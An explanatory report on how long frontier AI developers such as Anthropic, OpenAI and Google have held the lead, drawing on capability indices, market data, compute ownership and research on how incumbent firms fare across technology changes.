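# How durable is leadership among frontier AI developers, and why it matters for safety

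## What does it mean to lead in frontier AI?

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability of the day. At the start of December 2026, three American companies led: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models) and Google (Gemini). Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies followed. Much of the practical work of making such models safe happens inside these few firms, through staff know-how, internal policies and voluntary commitments. How long a company is likely to keep its lead therefore matters for safety as well as for business.

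### What a frontier developer makes, and what it needs

The product is a large model, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text or the next piece of a line of code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Researchers track progress with a score called perplexity, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. Further training turns the resulting base model into one that can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on its own. Consumers subscribe or use the model free, while businesses mostly pay according to how much they use.

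Frontier AI runs on specialised chips. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Developers use the chips' computing power, or "compute", for research, training and inference, which means running finished models for users. Two accounts of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public break down its spending on compute, though their figures differ. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports $8.9 billion for compute in the first half of the year, with less than a third going to serve customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure for research and development.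 In both accounts, most of the money goes to developing models that the company does not yet sell.

Such spending needs investors. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November and a private share sale together raised $107 billion. By then the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and Kahn notes that it must pay much of this even if customers use its models very little. Customers have made few commitments in return, and many can cut their usage or leave at short notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026), several executives said their IT teams avoid long commitments so that they can switch when another model pulls ahead.

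Data and researchers are harder to price. Pretraining uses large amounts of text and code, but later stages need practice tasks on which a computer can check the model's work, and developers now build many of these tasks themselves. Meta moved 3,000 engineers to this work, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, and hired leading researchers away from OpenAI and Anthropic. These details come from 卜's *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*, a July 2026 Chinese-language account of a report by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries.

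Pejic argues that model quality often rises in direct proportion to spending, which would make money the most important input. Meta and SpaceX fit this view poorly, because both spend vast sums and Pejic's own column says their models have little weight in the market.

### Three senses of leading

In *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the top companies published on 26 November 2026, Parekh (2026) called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google. Parekh looked first at model scores and then at revenue and valuations, while Pejic asked which companies could keep paying for better models. "Leading" can mean having the best model, being one of the few companies that might have it next, or controlling the resources needed to remain one of those companies.

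A company has the best model when that model scores highest on a broad measure of capability, but such measures can disagree. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked them in the opposite order on SemiAnalysis's own set of very hard professional tasks. The same two models top Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Rankings also depend on the kind of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that an earlier OpenAI model set the record in mathematics while an earlier Claude stayed ahead at writing software.

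Safety measures can lower a model's score. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers, filters that block some requests in areas such as hacking and biology, and a model gets no credit for a test question it refuses. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking without the three domains where the filters sometimes intervene, and OpenAI came first in that one too. The public record has a larger gap because outsiders can test only the models they can access. An unreleased OpenAI model scores about 0.73 on the company's internal perplexity scale (lower is better), compared with about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Parekh's reading of the company's chart. A developer can therefore be further ahead, or less far behind, than any published ranking suggests.

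A company can belong to the leading group without being first. It belongs if its best model is close enough to the top that its next release could take first place. The lead is the margin between the first developer and the second, in measured capability or in months. When the lead is small, first place can change hands several times while the group stays the same. Turnover is the rate at which members of the group are replaced, and it may be much lower than the rate at which first place changes hands.

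Ranking developers by the resources they control gives a different order again. Google holds around a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that share runs on chips Google designed. Epoch AI calculated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as depending almost entirely on the big cloud companies, which leaves both exposed to their suppliers' priorities. In July 2026, when an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how the company divides its chips between itself and its customers, he said that Google's own needs at the frontier come first (9to5Google, 2026).

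The large technology companies have also bought stakes in the AI developers that rent their computing capacity. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes their growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work and stresses that none is controlling. Anthropic's share structure limits such influence. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of one class of its stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires it.

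One set of contracts shows that a developer can lead in one of the three senses while being far from leading in another. Anthropic, which has the best model on at least one major index, rents computing power in SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's own Grok models trail well behind. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and already accounts for more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. Google also rents there, for about $920 million a month, although it owns more AI compute than anyone else.

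Ownership gives SpaceX less power over Anthropic than those sums suggest. After early 2027 Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would then need a new tenant. Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in the filing that Anthropic also buys from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and plans to set up its own data centres. Counting who owns the chips can therefore be misleading about who can train the next model. Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of who uses them, introduced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

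### The line-up at the start of December 2026

All three leading companies released new models in November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are close on most measures, including size. Parekh put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, with each company worth roughly $1.2 trillion.

Google's place in the leading group is more open to argument. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had come closer to the frontier than any Google model since February, level with one Claude model and just short of the top. Kan and colleagues, testing later Gemini 4 models in November, still judged Google "decisively behind". Its best entry scored 10.9% on their tasks, against 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. That result alone would make Google's membership doubtful. But Axios considered Google the company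 to beat only the winter before, and its supply of chips is unmatched. Kan and colleagues also concede that SemiAnalysis was wrong to predict Gemini's demise earlier in the year. A company that has held first place within the past year or so, and can pay for another attempt, belongs in the group.

Meta has ample resources but not a top ranking. According to figures relayed by 卜, it planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and to double its computing capacity the following year. Its models compete better on price than on peak ability. Artificial Analysis found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no competitor beat on both score and cost per task.

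SpaceX entered the field by buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used before the purchase. The unit, renamed Super Intelligence, now rents much of that capacity to competitors and made its first profit in the third quarter of 2026.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba and Moonshot released notable models in November, and DeepSeek competes at the cheap end of the market. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best such "open-weight" models are six to seven months behind the top closed ones in cybersecurity.

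### How one leader gives way to another

Succession means one developer taking another's place, either at the very top or in the leading group. It can happen by six routes.

- Overtaking by a known rival: a developer already in or near the leading group releases a better model. Axios traced first place from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between the autumn of 2025 and the following spring.
- Displacement by an entrant: a firm newly arrived in the field takes a place that an incumbent, an established firm, used to hold.
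- Spin-out: people leave a developer and found a competitor in the same field, as former OpenAI staff did when they started Anthropic in 2021.
- Acquisition: another company buys the developer and takes over its models, staff and equipment, as SpaceX did with xAI.
- Financial collapse: a developer can no longer pay for the compute it needs and drops out, however good its models are. Pejic sees OpenAI as exposed, with operating losses 24 times Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, though its revenue was still growing by about half every quarter.
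- Government intervention: a state bars, restricts or takes control of a developer, or steers business away from it. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the dispute appears among the dangers to the business that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, drew from the company's filing.

One of these routes can lead to another. A developer short of money may sell itself to a richer company before it fails, and a forced sale may prompt its researchers to leave and found a new one. The route also affects what a successor inherits. A buyer gets the old company's staff, documents and models, whereas a rival that overtakes it gets none of them.

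### Why the question bears on safety

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no law requires and that the company can change. A framework is also a voluntary commitment if the developer adopted it by choice.

Practices, knowledge and promises of this kind belong to particular companies, so their reach depends on which companies stay in the lead. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Competitors remained free to continue their own training. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones, a rule that could apply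 to the whole field. A company's governance also covers only that company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its board, but a competitor that overtook Anthropic would have no such trust unless it chose to create one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The November delay went a step beyond that reading, because Anthropic delayed its own work by six weeks while OpenAI was level with it.

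## How long have leads lasted so far?

Since early 2024, a new model has taken first place in AI about every seven weeks, according to the most detailed public record of who has led. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place in that record. The seven-week figure makes leadership look more fragile than it has been, because OpenAI has often replaced its own model at the top and because many of the changes involve margins too small to measure reliably.

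### How Epoch AI measures the lead

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Benchmarks wear out, since a test on which every good model scores nearly full marks can no longer rank them, and different models often take different tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with both problems by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Its method, as Epoch AI explains, comes partly from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. The index estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

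score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks.

Benchmarks can be compared through models that have been tested on more than one of them. If models that score 90% on one benchmark score only 20% on another, the second must be harder, so a good score on it counts for more when rating a new model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the full method and uses it to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

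Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an arbitrary scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so gaps are easier to understand when converted to time. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, one point equals about 26 days of progress, and a two-point lead equals about seven weeks.

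### The record by model and by company

GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next longest leads were much shorter, at 98 days for OpenAI's o1 and 96 for its smaller predecessor, o1-mini. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's index does not score models from before 2023, so an earlier model may also have had a long lead, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely.

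The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two explanations: GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. The evidence for increasingly fierce competition is weaker when changes in the lead are counted by company rather than by model. The dates in Epoch AI's tables show that OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes, while the other nine moved first place from one company to another.

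| Company in first place | From | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
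| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – |

OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between the end of GPT-4's run and June 2026. Google led twice, for a total of 45 days. The median company lead after GPT-4 lasted 78 days, or about eleven weeks, but OpenAI's last three leads each lasted roughly six months or longer, while its rivals' leads ended within twelve weeks. How long a single model stays in front depends heavily on how often companies release new ones, and OpenAI released many.

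OpenAI did less well in the summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 replaced the company's own Fable 5 in first place, with a score of 164. OpenAI retook the lead in September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166, according to Lee. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places by late November. In total, at least 20 models have led since GPT-4, and the lead has passed from one company to another at least ten times.

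### How many of these changes were real?

Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, however small. In June 2026, for example, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table published with Epoch AI's record of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.29 to 161.00. A later table, which covers models released up to early August, has Fable 5 in front again, by 162.48 to 161.71. Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever it adds benchmarks and models, and that is enough to reverse an order this close. The two models are effectively tied, since their confidence intervals in the table where GPT-5.5 Pro leads are nearly the same (158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5).

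In the later table from Epoch AI, which gives 90% confidence intervals, only two of the 17 new leaders scored clearly above the model they replaced. Those two, o1-mini and o1, came at the start of the reasoning era. A typical new leader beat the old one by about two points, less than the uncertainty on either score.

But small gains add up, so a fairer test counts a change only when a model's whole interval lies above that of the last clear leader. This test leaves six changes up to August 2026, to o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-4's lead lengthens to 18 months, and each completed lead after it lasts between 96 and 120 days. The lead moves from one company to another only twice, to Google in November 2025 and back to OpenAI the following March. Anthropic never leads clearly, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls short by less than a tenth of a point.

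This is a strict test, because two models can differ meaningfully even when their intervals overlap. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads "moderately". Either way, a clear lead has tended to last for months, and much of the time nobody could have said with confidence which model was best.

Other rankings differ on who led and when. By the spring of 2026, Axios put Anthropic ahead, while OpenAI still topped Epoch AI's index. On 3 September, Willison (2026) reported Artificial Analysis's first result for GPT-6 Astra, which put it five points behind Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed the two models tied.

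### Are the followers closing in?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looked at the whole field as well as the top. Its main source is LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 422 models from 59 organisations. The analysis concentrates on eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, that have ratings for the whole period.

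To measure catching up, they took each new release and compared the developer's improvement in a category with its previous gap behind the best rival there:

improvement = η + γ + β × gap + error.

Here η is a constant for each developer in each category, and γ is a constant for each category in each quarter. Raman and colleagues estimated β at 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap ten points wider goes with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study, and the effect was strongest among weaker models. Chance could explain some of this, since a model that scored badly by luck would tend to be followed by a better one. They tested for this and concluded that noise alone does not explain the pattern.

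Even with a coefficient of 0.48, a follower can remain behind the leader indefinitely, because its progress also depends on the constant η. Suppose the leader gains 20 points with each release, while a follower gains a constant 10 points plus 0.48 of its gap. The gap then settles at about 21 points, where both improve at the same rate. The coefficient is therefore good evidence that gaps do not grow without limit, but weaker evidence that followers overtake leaders.

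According to the theoretical part of the paper, gaps disappear altogether if lagging developers' gains stay in proportion to their gaps and extra investment brings ever smaller improvements for everyone. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily by 14 points a year, with no sign that gains at the top are slowing, though spending has grown enormously over the same period.

Raman and colleagues also found that the field became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding is not only due to companies releasing several similar models.

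Developers nonetheless kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses. After adjusting for each developer's overall level, 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Relative to their overall levels, Anthropic was persistently weaker in the English category and the Canadian company Cohere was persistently stronger in creative writing. A company that is behind overall can therefore still be the right choice for a particular job.

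Arena votes may exaggerate the convergence, because they record which answer people prefer, and ordinary users may struggle to tell apart two models that both answer well. On harder tests, fewer developers are near the top. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October 2026, giving 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's best model came next, eight points behind the leader.

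### Who has belonged to the leading group?

No company has reached first place on Epoch AI's index for the first time since Google did in March 2025. Anthropic led within three years of its founding, so a new company can reach the top, but no other newcomer has done so. The ranking among the companies that have led has changed far more than the list of those companies.

One bad month should not remove a company from the group. Three weeks after that eight-point gap, Artificial Analysis scored a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

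Meta and xAI are better tests of membership, because both came close to first place and then dropped back. The table below uses scores from Epoch AI's later table. "Months behind" is the time since any model first reached the same score.

| Developer | Model | Released | Points behind leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 | 7 |
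| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 8.2 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 4.1 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 8.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 12.5 | 9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4 |
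| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 6.1 | 5 |

In July 2024 Meta was one point behind the leader, close enough to belong to the leading group. Nine months later Llama 4 was nearly 12 points behind and scored lower than a small OpenAI model from the previous September. Meta took a year to release Muse Spark, which recovered about half of the lost ground. Its successor in July 2026 was seven months behind, the same lag as Llama 4.

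The next version, Muse Spark 1.3, scored higher than OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in Artificial Analysis's first result for Astra, which Willison quoted. Artificial Analysis raised Astra's score within days, so Meta's advantage may have come from a provisional figure. Still, after falling more than half a year behind, Meta was again competing with OpenAI's best model on a broad index. Its money and data centres had kept a recovery possible while its models were uncompetitive.

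xAI came nearer to first place than any other company that has never held it. In July 2025 Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's o3-pro, well inside the margin of error. That put xAI in the leading group, but a year later Grok 4.5 was almost nine points behind.

These two cases suggest that most of the turnover happens at the edge of the group. Meta and xAI moved in and out of it within about a year, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept returning to the front. Less than three years of data cannot show how stable this core of three companies is.

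### What do customers' choices show?

Markets give a different view of leadership, though it depends on what is counted. Businesses that build AI into their own software pay developers for access through an API, a connection between one program and another. Anthropic receives 55% of this spending, nearly double OpenAI's share, according to a figure Pejic cites from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The figure also misses much of Google's business, because Google bundles AI with its office software and cloud services. Anthropic also had more total revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, at $17 billion compared with $10 billion.

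Consumers have been slower to switch. ChatGPT is still the dominant chatbot, though Pejic judges that its lead is "shrinking dramatically" as Google promotes Gemini through its search engine and phones. Habit and distribution influence consumers' choice of chatbot more than a few points on an index, so a company can keep its users for some time after a competitor releases a better model.

Leads have changed faster on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. On 30 November 2026, customers there spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). This figure covers only one day on one platform, where customers can easily switch models.

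The order changes again when developers are ranked by text processed instead of money. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models 33%. Cheap models can process a lot of text while earning little. EconoTimes found that paid use on the platform, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending rose 7.6-fold.

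Use on OpenRouter has also become less concentrated. Raman and colleagues calculated that the effective number of developers, a count that gives more weight to developers with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Even so, models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70% of the tokens that the researchers could match to a rating.

Akimitsu measures competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

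HHI = 10,000 × Σs².

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu gives a score of about 490 for frontier developers in 2025, equivalent to about 20 firms of equal size. That figure appears to be based on the number of models released, so a minor model counts as much as GPT-5. The sample contains 164 models for that year, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Calculated from use on OpenRouter, the index is 1,149, equivalent to about nine equal firms.

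Neither number describes the top of the field very well. By Menlo's estimate of business spending, Anthropic's 55% share alone contributes 3,025 points, far above the threshold for high concentration. Applying the same formula to days in first place between February 2024 and June 2026 gives about 6,600, equivalent to one and a half firms. Very few organisations have led, though many can build a respectable model and customers on open platforms use those models.

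### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

The two categories only partly overlap. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3.7-Max only as a service, while OpenAI and Google have published weights for smaller models and kept their best ones closed.

The best Chinese models of summer 2026 were four to five months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. The gap has not shrunk steadily. DeepSeek-R1 came within about a month of the leader in January 2025, but DeepSeek's April 2026 flagship was nearly nine months behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is within that range.

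Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. When Artificial Analysis switched most of its index to private tests in October 2026, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. The top open-weight entry was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The earlier gap was probably smaller partly because the tests were too easy or too familiar, although the new mix of subjects may also suit closed models better. Epoch AI's index draws partly on public tests and self-reported scores from developers, so its estimated lag of four or five months is more likely to be too low than too high.

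### The models that rankings leave out

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's table lists an unreleased Google system, the AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no score. The dates are release dates, so they show when a company chose to release a capability, which may be months after its researchers had it.

First place may therefore change hands because of two companies' release policies more than their research. For example, one company may hold back a better model for safety tests while the other releases its model immediately. The gap between release dates probably understates how far Chinese and open-weight developers are behind, because the leading companies may keep their strongest models private for longer than those developers do.

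## When do established firms survive a change of technology?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken first place from one another by improving the same broad kind of model, so we can't tell from their record what would happen if a different technology replaced it. Researchers have studied such changes in many older industries, comparing the firms that survived with those that did not. Incumbents tend to do worst when a change devalues both their technical skills and everything else they own. They have often profited from a technology they did not invent when newcomers still needed something only the incumbents had, such as a national telephone network.

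### Do the old skills still count?

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 1986 paper by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson. They used the term "technological discontinuity" for an advance so large that no improvement of the old technology can compete with it. They called a discontinuity competence-enhancing if it builds on what established firms already know, and competence-destroying if developing and making the new product takes skills that those firms lack.

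Incumbents start ahead after a competence-enhancing change, and newcomers have even more to learn. After a competence-destroying change, both start from about the same point, but the incumbent's staff, equipment and habits are suited to the old technology. Tushman and Anderson therefore predicted that competence-destroying changes would bring in more new firms and drive out more old ones.

They tested this on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the results supported their basic hypotheses. But the sample was small: Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, count eight discontinuities in the three industries over a combined 165 years. None of the airline changes was competence-destroying, so the comparison between the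 two types depends on cement and minicomputers.

The shift to electronic desk calculators shows the mechanism at its harshest, because the established makers' engineering skills and service networks lost their value at the same time. These firms knew how to build electromechanical calculators from moving parts and had service staff to maintain them. Electronic calculators were more reliable, and ordinary office-equipment shops could sell them.

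### When the parts stay the same

Some leaders have lost their position to products made from familiar parts. Xerox, which invented the plain-paper copier, faced smaller copiers from competitors in the mid-1970s. These machines required little new science, but Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competing product and lost half its market share in that time.

Henderson and Clark (1990) explain such cases in *Architectural Innovation* by separating knowledge of a product's individual parts (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts work together (architectural knowledge). An architectural innovation rearranges the parts but keeps the basic idea behind each one. For a company that makes large ceiling fans, the portable fan would be an architectural innovation. It still has a motor, blades and controls, but the size of the motor now affects the blades and the housing in new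 ways.

Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms organise themselves around its parts. A fan company, for example, has a motor group and a blade group, and the two groups discuss whatever matters in that design. Engineers learn which information they can ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save time, and eventually people follow them without thinking. A radically new technology would obviously call for new expertise, but a rearrangement of known parts looks familiar, so the firm may not notice that its habits no longer fit the product.

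Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to print a circuit. They gathered cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. The industry went through four architectural changes, and a different firm took the lead each time. The table gives firms' shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986.

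| Generation of aligner | Leading firm | An earlier leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In those machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage both. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer, so the mechanism that sets the gap has to be very precise. Kasper made only small changes to its existing mechanism. When customers complained that its proximity aligner was inaccurate, Kasper blamed their wafer processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. A Kasper team examined Canon's new machine and dismissed it as a copy of their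 own, overlooking its redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981. It had other problems, including manufacturing difficulties and rapid changes of top management, but Henderson and Clark consider its outdated architectural knowledge a critical factor.

Established firms fared poorly even when they moved first. Citing Henderson's research, Gans (2016) reports in *When innovations threaten the organizational model* that newcomers captured more than half the market, on average, in the first year of each wave. An incumbent that was first with a new design gained only 7%.

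Gans presents Canon as the exception, a firm that kept its market share through every wave of technology because its engineers worked in close teams with experience of several generations of it. Henderson and Clark's figures, however, show Canon's share falling from 67% of proximity aligners to 21% of scanners and 9% of first-generation steppers. Canon lost its lead, although it stayed in business while its early competitors disappeared.

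### Who gains more from an invention?

Other explanations are based on financial incentives. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces the monopolist's own product, because some of the new sales only replace old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that if a newcomer gets the invention, the monopolist loses more than the newcomer gains, because competition reduces the industry's total profit.

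An invented example shows how both arguments can be correct. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year and would earn 150 if it also owned the new technology. If a newcomer owned it instead, the two firms would compete, and the newcomer would earn 60 and the incumbent 40.

- If nobody else is likely to develop the invention, the incumbent gains 150 − 100 = 50 from it. A newcomer would gain 60, so the newcomer has the stronger incentive.
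- If a newcomer will develop it unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent gains 150 − 40 = 110. It should now be willing to outspend the newcomer.

In the second case, the incumbent has more at stake whenever a monopoly would earn more than the two competing firms combined. So an incumbent has reason to delay if it thinks it can postpone the change, and reason to invest heavily if it expects an imminent challenge.

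Gilbert and Newbery's result also assumes that the firm willing to spend the most will get the invention, but research is rarely that predictable. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum showed that when the timing of a breakthrough is uncertain, the newcomer can again have the stronger incentive to innovate. The incumbent keeps earning from its old product until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry.

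The history of photography fits none of these models very well. Digital cameras threatened Kodak's film sales, so the replacement effect should have made Kodak reluctant to invest in them. Yet *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) notes that Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975 and that 40 to 50% of its patents concerned digital technology by the early 1990s. Polaroid devoted 42% of its research and development (R&D) spending to digital imaging by 1989. Polaroid still declared bankruptcy in 2001, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. A simple lack of investment therefore cannot explain their failure.

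### Disruption from below

Clayton Christensen offered a different explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A disruptive product starts out worse than existing products by mainstream customers' standards but appeals to a small group with different needs. Incumbents listen to their best customers and leave this small market to newcomers. The product then improves until mainstream customers want it too, and by then the newcomers have the experience and the sales.

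Christensen's main case was the disk drive. Smaller drives held less data, so they were of little use in large computers, but they suited the new desktop machines. In his account, the established manufacturers had the money and skill to make small drives but kept investing in larger ones because their existing customers wanted them.

Later tests have raised doubts about how often events follow this pattern. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's own examples. Only seven met all four conditions they checked: the incumbents had been improving their products, those products had come to exceed what customers needed, the incumbents could have responded, and they had failed because of the disruption.

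King and Tucci (2002) studied the disk-drive industry and found that firms with more experience in existing markets were more likely to enter new ones. This does not fit the idea that experience traps a firm among its old customers, but a firm can enter a market and still do badly there.

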